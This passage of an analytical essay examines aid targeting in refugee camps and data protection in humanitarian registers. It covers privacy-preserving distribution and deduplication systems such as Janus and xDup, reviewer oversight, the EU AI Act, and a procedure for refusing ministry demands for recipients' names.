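Kakuma in August 2025 looks more like the second column, because so many households depended entirely on aid. But 33% of refugee households could meet their basic food needs in 2025, about the same proportion as WFP cut off. If they were the same households, the ranking was much better than its critics claim. The interviews suggest that many of the households cut off could not meet those needs, but nobody has published a count.

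Targeting mistakes were less risky under the Rohingya tiers of April 2026, because even the lowest tier gave $7 per person a month. A family of six that belonged in the top tier but was placed in the bottom one received $42 a month instead of $72. In Kakuma, a similar mistake left a family with no ration.

But families in those camps can't legally work, which limits how much their incomes can differ and weakens the case for ranking them. The top tier also stayed at $12, so the neediest families received no more than before, though the tiers spared them a cut that equal shares would have spread across everyone.

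### Checking the families who were cut off

An agency could settle much of this dispute cheaply. Interviewers who work for neither WFP nor the government could visit 400 randomly chosen households in Categories 3 and 4 and record what they eat, what they earn and what their neighbours give them. If 40% could not feed themselves, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. At $20 per interview, the survey would cost $8,000, as much as a month's full rations for 400 people. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck doubt that agencies should spend shrinking budgets on measuring need instead of meeting it, but this sum is small compared with the value of the food that the categories redirect.

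The interviewers should also visit Category 1 households. If these households have about as few resources of their own as those in Category 4, better data will not fix the ranking, and WFP should go back to equal shares. If the categories differ a lot and few needy families are in the wrong one, WFP has a good case for keeping the categories.

WFP could test whether tiers improve health by randomly assigning whole neighbourhoods of a camp to either equal shares or two tiers, with the same average amount of food per person in each group. After several months, researchers would compare how many children were malnourished and how much food had moved between households. The neighbourhoods would have to be large, because people also share with relatives a few streets away.

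WFP may be able to test its cutoff without randomly assigning families to get nothing, which nobody should do. If the categories rest on a score, families just on either side of the line between Categories 3 and 4 are almost alike, except that only one group gets a cash payment. If the children in the other group are clearly thinner, those families could not manage without aid, and the line is in the wrong place.

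## Turning neutrality and do no harm into design requirements

If WFP surveyed the families it cut off in Kakuma, it would learn how many could not feed themselves, but it would still have to decide how many is too many. It should decide before the survey, because an agency that sets the limit afterwards can always choose one it has met. The humanitarian principles raise the same difficulty. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2025) cites an ICRC strategy under which all technology choices "must be measured against neutrality, independence and impartiality". To measure a system this way, somebody has to specify how it could break each principle, and then check whether it does.

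### Neutrality: who controls the system and what it reveals

No party to the conflict should host, train or audit the system alone. A host can copy the data or switch the system off. Whoever trains a model supplies its examples of need, so an army could teach it to put soldiers' families first. A sole auditor can hide what it finds or use the audit to read the register. The same limits should apply to a company that works for one side's army.

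An agency can test how it hosts its register by supposing that soldiers seize every machine in the building and detain the staff. If the soldiers could then read the register, the arrangement fails, even if both sides had signed an agreement to share the server. Leaving the decryption key with someone abroad who can refuse to use it would pass the test.

Agencies also need to repeat their audits, because suppliers change their software after selling it. Coppi advises agencies to assume that any outside digital system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they cannot audit it. A contract could bar the supplier from switching on a new feature until the agency has tested it.

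The system should also not produce anything that helps one side identify its opponents. Even a table of totals can help with this. Suppose a district has 120 registered men aged 18 to 30, and three of them come from a village the rebels hold. The agency hides every count below ten, but the table still shows the total of 120, and the other villages add up to 117, so anyone can work out that the hidden count is three.

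The agency could add 20 fictional families of deserters to a test copy of the register. It would then give outside analysts the system's reports, along with what an army probably already knows, and ask them to find those families. If the analysts do clearly better with the reports than without them, the agency should change the reports. It should repeat the test using what the opposing army probably knows, since each army has different files. The ICRC also regards protecting personal data as part of preserving its neutrality.

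### Do no harm: less data, kept apart, with a plan to delete it

For every question on the registration form, the agency should be able to name a decision that depends on the answer. Household size, for example, affects the ration. A father's former employer probably doesn't affect any decision, but it would interest a ministry looking for deserters. Staff can test a question by deleting every household's answer to it from a copy of the data and running the ranking again. If almost no household's place changes, they should drop the question.

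Information about identity belongs in a separate file from information about need. Staff who rank households need to know that six people are sleeping in a school, but not their names. Staff at the gate can check that a card is genuine without seeing how poor its owner is. A random number can link the two files, and very few people should be able to join them. Even without names, neighbours would recognise a household of eleven with a blind grandfather, so the need file should use broad bands such as "more than eight people".

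Some agencies also issue identity documents. The Engine Room (2023) distinguishes general identity systems from single-purpose registers, and notes that UNHCR is the only humanitarian organisation with a legal mandate to provide displaced and stateless people with general identity documents. The article in The New Humanitarian suggests that if UNHCR must collect biometrics for these documents, it should not use them when distributing food and shelter.

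Collecting too little data also does harm. In some cases Ukraine's government refused to share even very limited personal information about recipients, although aid workers considered it crucial for deciding whom to help first. An agency should therefore collect the least data that still lets it find the neediest people.

Finally, an agency needs to plan deletion before it has to leave. The ICRC's data protection rules cover retention, destruction and erasure, but staff also need time to carry such rules out. If 40 laptops hold parts of the register and two technicians each take ten minutes to wipe one, the job will take 200 minutes, and fighters may be an hour away. If the laptops hold only encrypted data and the key is abroad, someone there can destroy the key in a minute.

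Destroying every record would also hurt recipients, who may need one to prove what they are owed or to find a lost child. The plan should specify which records to keep and list every partner, bank and phone company that holds data. Staff should move a copy of the records to be kept out of the country early, and they should rehearse the plan and time it. With an up-to-date list of what each machine holds, an agency can also warn the right people after a seizure.

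### Impartiality: errors for each group

An agency can check its impartiality by publishing its criteria and its exclusion error (the share of eligible households left out) for each group. Suppose a system leaves out 30 of 100 eligible households, an error of 30%. It leaves out 20 of the 80 long-settled households (25%) and 10 of the 20 newly arrived households (50%). If the agency had set a limit in advance that no group's error could be more than ten percentage points above the overall figure, this system would fail, because the error for new arrivals is 20 points above it.

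Twenty households are too few for a firm conclusion. With 100 eligible households in each group, the margins of error would be about eight and ten points, small enough to distinguish 25% from 50%.

To compare error rates across ethnic groups, someone has to ask people their ethnicity, but the register should not record it. Independent interviewers could ask a sample, calculate each group's error rate and then delete the answers. If a group is small and in danger, the agency should give its figures to an outside reviewer and not publish them, because a published table can reveal that the group lives in the area.

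### The ICRC's biometrics policy

The ICRC has already turned "do no harm" into a rule that an inspector could check. Its Assembly adopted a biometrics policy on 28 August 2019, partly to comply with that principle (ICRC, 2019). *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) summarises the policy's main storage rule, which is that, whenever possible, biometric templates must stay on a device that the recipient holds.

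In their account of how the ICRC reached its biometrics policy, Hayes and Marelli (2023) write that the policy accepts biometrics as legitimate and valuable but rules out central biometric databases in the short term. The ICRC has also said that for now it uses only biometrics stored on something the person owns. The version of the policy on the ICRC's website dates from August 2019. The policy must follow the ICRC's general data protection rules, which were revised in 2019 and again in 2025.

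A fingerprint stored on a card can confirm that the holder is the card's owner, but it can't show whether that person has already registered and received another card. The ICRC has worked with researchers on a separate system for each task.

### Handing out aid without a list of names

Anyone who takes a paper distribution list learns about everybody on it. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues had each household carry its own record on a token, which is either a smart card or a phone. They worked out the requirements in weekly meetings with the ICRC's data protection staff for more than a year. The card version works as follows:

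1. At registration, staff decide whether the household qualifies, usually with help from local people. They write its entitlement on the card, for example five bags of rice a month. The card creates a secret key, k, and any other cards for the same household get the same key.
2. On distribution day, the station sends the card the current month and a list of cancelled cards. If the card is not on the list and has not been used that month, it calculates a tag, F(k, month). F is a function whose results look random to anyone without k. The card sends the station the tag, the entitlement and a digital signature that proves the card is genuine.
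3. The station checks the signature and looks for the tag among those it has already seen that month. A second card from the same household would produce the same tag, so staff can refuse it. Next month the tag will be different, and the station cannot link it to this one.
4. For the auditor, the card also locks the entitlement, m, inside a commitment, C = gᵐ × hʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. Nobody can work out m from C alone. But multiplying the commitments for 5, 3 and 4 bags gives a commitment to 12 bags, so the auditor can confirm the total without seeing what any household received.

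A phone's owner could tamper with its software, so the phone version uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the station verify a claim without access to the data behind it. Both versions follow fixed mathematical rules and use no machine learning.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration staff | Who is in the household, its circumstances and its entitlement | When and where it collects aid |
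| Distribution staff | The entitlement, and that the card is valid and unused this month | The household's name or earlier visits |
| Auditor | The total amount and the number of households | Any household's identity or entitlement |

The privacy proof for the distribution station covers only households with the same entitlement. If just one family is owed eleven bags, staff can recognise it every month. Offering only a few standard ration sizes would reduce this problem, although staff may recognise people's faces anyway.

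In tests on a prototype card, registration took under a tenth of a second. Collection took less than five seconds, most of it spent checking a list of 512 cancelled cards. At that speed, the card steps for 1,000 households would take under an hour and a half. The phone version also finished within seconds, even with 1,024 cancelled households.

The system depends on honest registration staff, since a corrupt clerk can enrol invented families. The registration office still knows who qualified and why, so a raid there could expose everyone. If there are several distribution points, they have to exchange tags or assign each family to a single point. A fingerprint check on the card would stop a thief from using it, but nothing in the system stops a commander from taking the rice afterwards.

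Like a fingerprint scan, the audit can't detect short rations, because it confirms how much food people's cards entitled them to but not how much they received.

A later design, *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (2024), lets cards hold different balances. Cards that cannot communicate with each other get updates through the vendors, without exposing recipients. The researchers built a prototype and consider it practical for medium-sized programmes.

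### Janus: finding duplicates with two computers

The other system looks for people who register twice. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between a computer at the registration desk and a second that the agency keeps somewhere safer, such as Geneva. Staff first decide whether a new arrival is eligible, then scan their fingers or eyes. The two computers jointly compare the scan with those of everyone already registered. The desk gets only a yes or no, and the second computer gets neither the answer nor any information about the scan.

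If the answer is no, the system adds the new person. One version splits the template into two random-looking halves. For example, if the template is 1011, the desk might keep the random string 0110 while Geneva keeps 1101, which has a 1 wherever the template and the random string differ. Neither half reveals anything alone, but combining them recovers 1011. The desk then deletes the original scan. The computers replace both halves from time to time, so a thief who steals one half in January and the other in June cannot combine them.

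The researchers built three versions.

| Version | People already registered | Time for one check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split templates | 1,000 | 39 seconds (two irises) or 52 seconds (four fingers) | Too slow for large programmes |
| Calculations on encrypted templates | 8,000 | 40 seconds (two irises) or 4.4 seconds (four fingers) | Sends 56 to 155 megabytes per check |
| Protected area inside a chip | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Attackers have broken into such chips |

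EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend the encrypted version for large programmes and split templates for small ones.

The large number of comparisons makes accuracy difficult. If one comparison wrongly finds a match with probability p, a new person checked against N others is wrongly flagged with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01% and N = 10,000, this is 63%, so the system would wrongly flag most newcomers. If errors on different fingers are independent, requiring four fingers to match, each with a 1% error rate, cuts p to 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The chance of wrongly flagging a newcomer then falls to about one in 10,000. The researchers used random data instead of real fingerprints and did not measure error rates, so their tests don't show how often Janus would turn away a hungry person. Reducing these errors also requires more fingerprints, which conflicts with collecting as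 little data as possible.

A militia that captured the desk would not get readable templates. But as long as the second computer kept responding, the militia could force people to the scanner and learn whether each one had registered. Wouter Lueks, who worked on both systems, explains in Koltermann (2024), in *JANUS*, that someone in Geneva can stop this by shutting the system down, but that person has to know about the capture first. The desk could lock itself each morning until a staff member confirms that it is safe, and staff held at gunpoint could enter a different code.

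Janus also assumes that the two computers never pool their data. The ICRC's headquarters and local branches have separate systems, but they belong to one organisation, and an attacker who got into both could rebuild the templates.

There appears to be no public account of either system serving real recipients. In October 2024, Lueks was still only imagining a prototype that combined them. Idiap's *PRiMEAiD* describes a research project on safer biometrics for aid that was due to run from September 2024 to September 2026. Biometric Update's *Idiap leads project on biometric template protection for aid distribution efficiency* lists the ICRC among the project's partners.

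### Finding duplicates between agencies

Agencies can also look for people registered with more than one agency without using biometrics or sharing their lists. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) turns each person's name, birth date and other details into a string of 511 ones and zeros, so that similar records give similar strings. Two records count as a possible match if their strings differ in at most 132 places. Field offices split each string into two random-looking parts and send one part to each of two headquarters, which compare the strings without seeing the records.

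The researchers estimate that checking 2,048 new people against 131,072 existing records would take about three hours, while an earlier method would take 84 times as long. On invented records with typical spelling mistakes, the system missed 0.6% of duplicates. The researchers aimed to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of new registrations, or about two people in a batch of that size. When a registration is flagged, representatives of the agencies meet, compare the full records and decide.

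Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls one field office could type in names and learn who has registered elsewhere. A ministry could use this to search for the father in the school building. Limiting the number of searches would slow a search for thousands of people, but not a search for one. They also warn of "privacy-washing", where the privacy technology makes a harmful use of data look acceptable.

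### When a reviewer has to decide

Nowak's rule that software may queue cases for review but never reject anyone works only if someone reviews the cases. Auditors found that WFP staff in southern Yemen had not reviewed 55,035 possible duplicates. If an agency stops a family's food until someone reviews its case, the delay has the same effect as a rejection. The rule therefore needs a deadline and a default. For example, if no named person has decided within 14 days, the family keeps its ration.

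The deadline determines how many reviewers the agency needs. Reviewing 5,000 cases at ten minutes each takes about 833 hours. To finish in two weeks, the agency needs ten or eleven reviewers working 40 hours a week. With only two, it will miss the deadline or the reviewers will approve cases without reading them.

The evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes is mixed. Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee, and cites work by Ben Green. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who assessed criminal defendants with an algorithm's advice did worse than the algorithm alone and could not tell how accurate its predictions were.

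Staff of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the members of the public in Green and Chen's experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a family's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The staff were experienced and had other information about each family. Aid reviewers probably need the same advantages, such as time to phone the family and ask a neighbour.

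Janus makes such a review harder because it returns only a yes or a no. A reviewer can't look up the supposed duplicate and see that the record belongs to a cousin. An agency using Janus would need another way to clear people who were wrongly flagged, such as a second scan with different fingers or a trusted local witness.

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping in cases whose answers it already knows. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the agency should assume they miss about 60% of similar real ones. It should then give them more time or better information, or stop relying on them to make a poor model safe.

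Families also need a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The agency should tell families in their own language why it dropped them, and keep feeding those who appeal until they get an answer. Suppose an agency spends $600,000 a month on 10,000 families and drops 1,000 of them. If 200 appeal and each appeal takes two weeks, feeding them in the meantime costs $6,000, or 1% of the monthly budget. If all 1,000 appeal, it costs $30,000. That money comes out of other people's rations, so the agency should set it aside before making the cuts.

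### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of this a legal duty. As Nowak explains, Annex III, point 5(a), classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of such systems, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

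As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A register that an agency starts now will probably still be in use in December 2027, so the agency should design for these duties either way.

The Act covers only part of the aid sector. A charity that ranks its own recipients clearly falls under point 5(a) only if it acts on behalf of a public authority. UN agencies have legal immunity. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, so a fixed rule could cut off the same family without triggering any of these duties. Nowak intends to meet these duties even where the law does not require it. Other agencies could do the same, and apply them to fixed rules too, because a family cut off by a fixed rule is harmed just as much.

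### Why a weight is a price

A designer can build a norm into software as a weight or as a constraint. If it is a weight, another party can pay to override it. Suppose an agency scores a proposed deal with a ministry like this:

value = meals delivered − w × names released

Suppose the agency sets w, the number of meals subtracted for each name it hands over, at 100. The ministry wants 20,000 names and offers to open a road that would let through 3 million meals. The deal scores 3,000,000 − 100 × 20,000 = 1,000,000, so the system recommends accepting it. If the agency doubles w to 200, the same deal scores −1,000,000. But the ministry can then close a second road and offer to open both, which would let through 5 million meals in total. The score returns to 1,000,000, and the system again recommends handing over the names, in exchange for food the ministry itself was blocking.

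A system that is barred from giving names to any party to the conflict will refuse the ministry whatever it offers. If the ministry believes this, it gains nothing by closing the second road. Encryption can make the constraint more believable. If only someone in Geneva can open the file, an official has less to gain by threatening the clerk.

Constraints should be few and forbid specific acts that the agency controls. A rule against ever increasing anyone's risk would end all aid, because any queue for food can attract an attack. Weights suit considerations that people may reasonably trade off, such as a disability against a lost harvest. The agency can let recipients or donors influence those weights without letting them buy control of the register of recipients.

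### When refusing data means people go hungry

Suppose the ministry closes the roads anyway, and 20,000 people have food for 14 days. The agency's rule against releasing names then conflicts with its duty to feed people. The agency can't take the names back once the ministry has them, so it should withhold them while the food lasts and use those days to look for another solution.

People have to make the final choice, and they should agree on a procedure before any ministry makes a demand. The country director should not decide alone, because the ministry can arrest the director's staff. A five-member panel outside the country could decide instead: the head of the agency, its data protection officer, a nutrition specialist and two people from the affected community who live beyond the ministry's reach. Donors and governments would have no seat. Releasing names would require four votes. The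 ICRC's Data Protection Office, which has full independence to supervise how the organisation handles personal data, is a partial model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The country director asks for the demand in writing, including which details the ministry wants, why, and under what law |
| 2–7 | The agency offers totals or truck inspections instead, tries other routes and asks other governments to intervene |
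| 3–7 | Staff privately ask a sample of families what they want, and estimate who would go hungry first |
| 8 | The panel votes and records its reasons, including any dissent |
| 9–13 | An outside reviewer, such as a retired judge, can send the decision back once |
| 14 | The food runs out |
| 44 | The reviewer checks what happened to the families |

The record should include any arrests or deportations the ministry has carried out, and every alternative it rejected. Letting each family choose whether to share its name could be dangerous, though it looks fairer than a single decision for everyone. If 19,900 people agree and 100 refuse, the ministry may be able to work out who refused and will want to know why. The panel should use the interviews to learn what most families want and fear, and then apply one decision to everyone.

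To avoid taking sides, the agency should publish the procedure and use it with every government and armed group. Agencies working in the same district should adopt it together, or the ministry will pressure the weakest one.

Because this procedure allows exceptions, a ministry willing to starve people for long enough might still get some names. The agency should therefore allow no exception where the party asking is already killing or torturing people like those on the list. In other cases, the ministry has less hope of getting names through a slow, recorded decision that needs four votes than through a private meeting with a frightened country director.

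If the panel refuses to release names, health workers should weigh children every week, and the panel should meet again if malnutrition passes a level it set on day 8. If the panel votes to release them, the agency should send only the details the ministry needs for its stated purpose, and warn every family several days beforehand so that the father in the school building has some time to leave.
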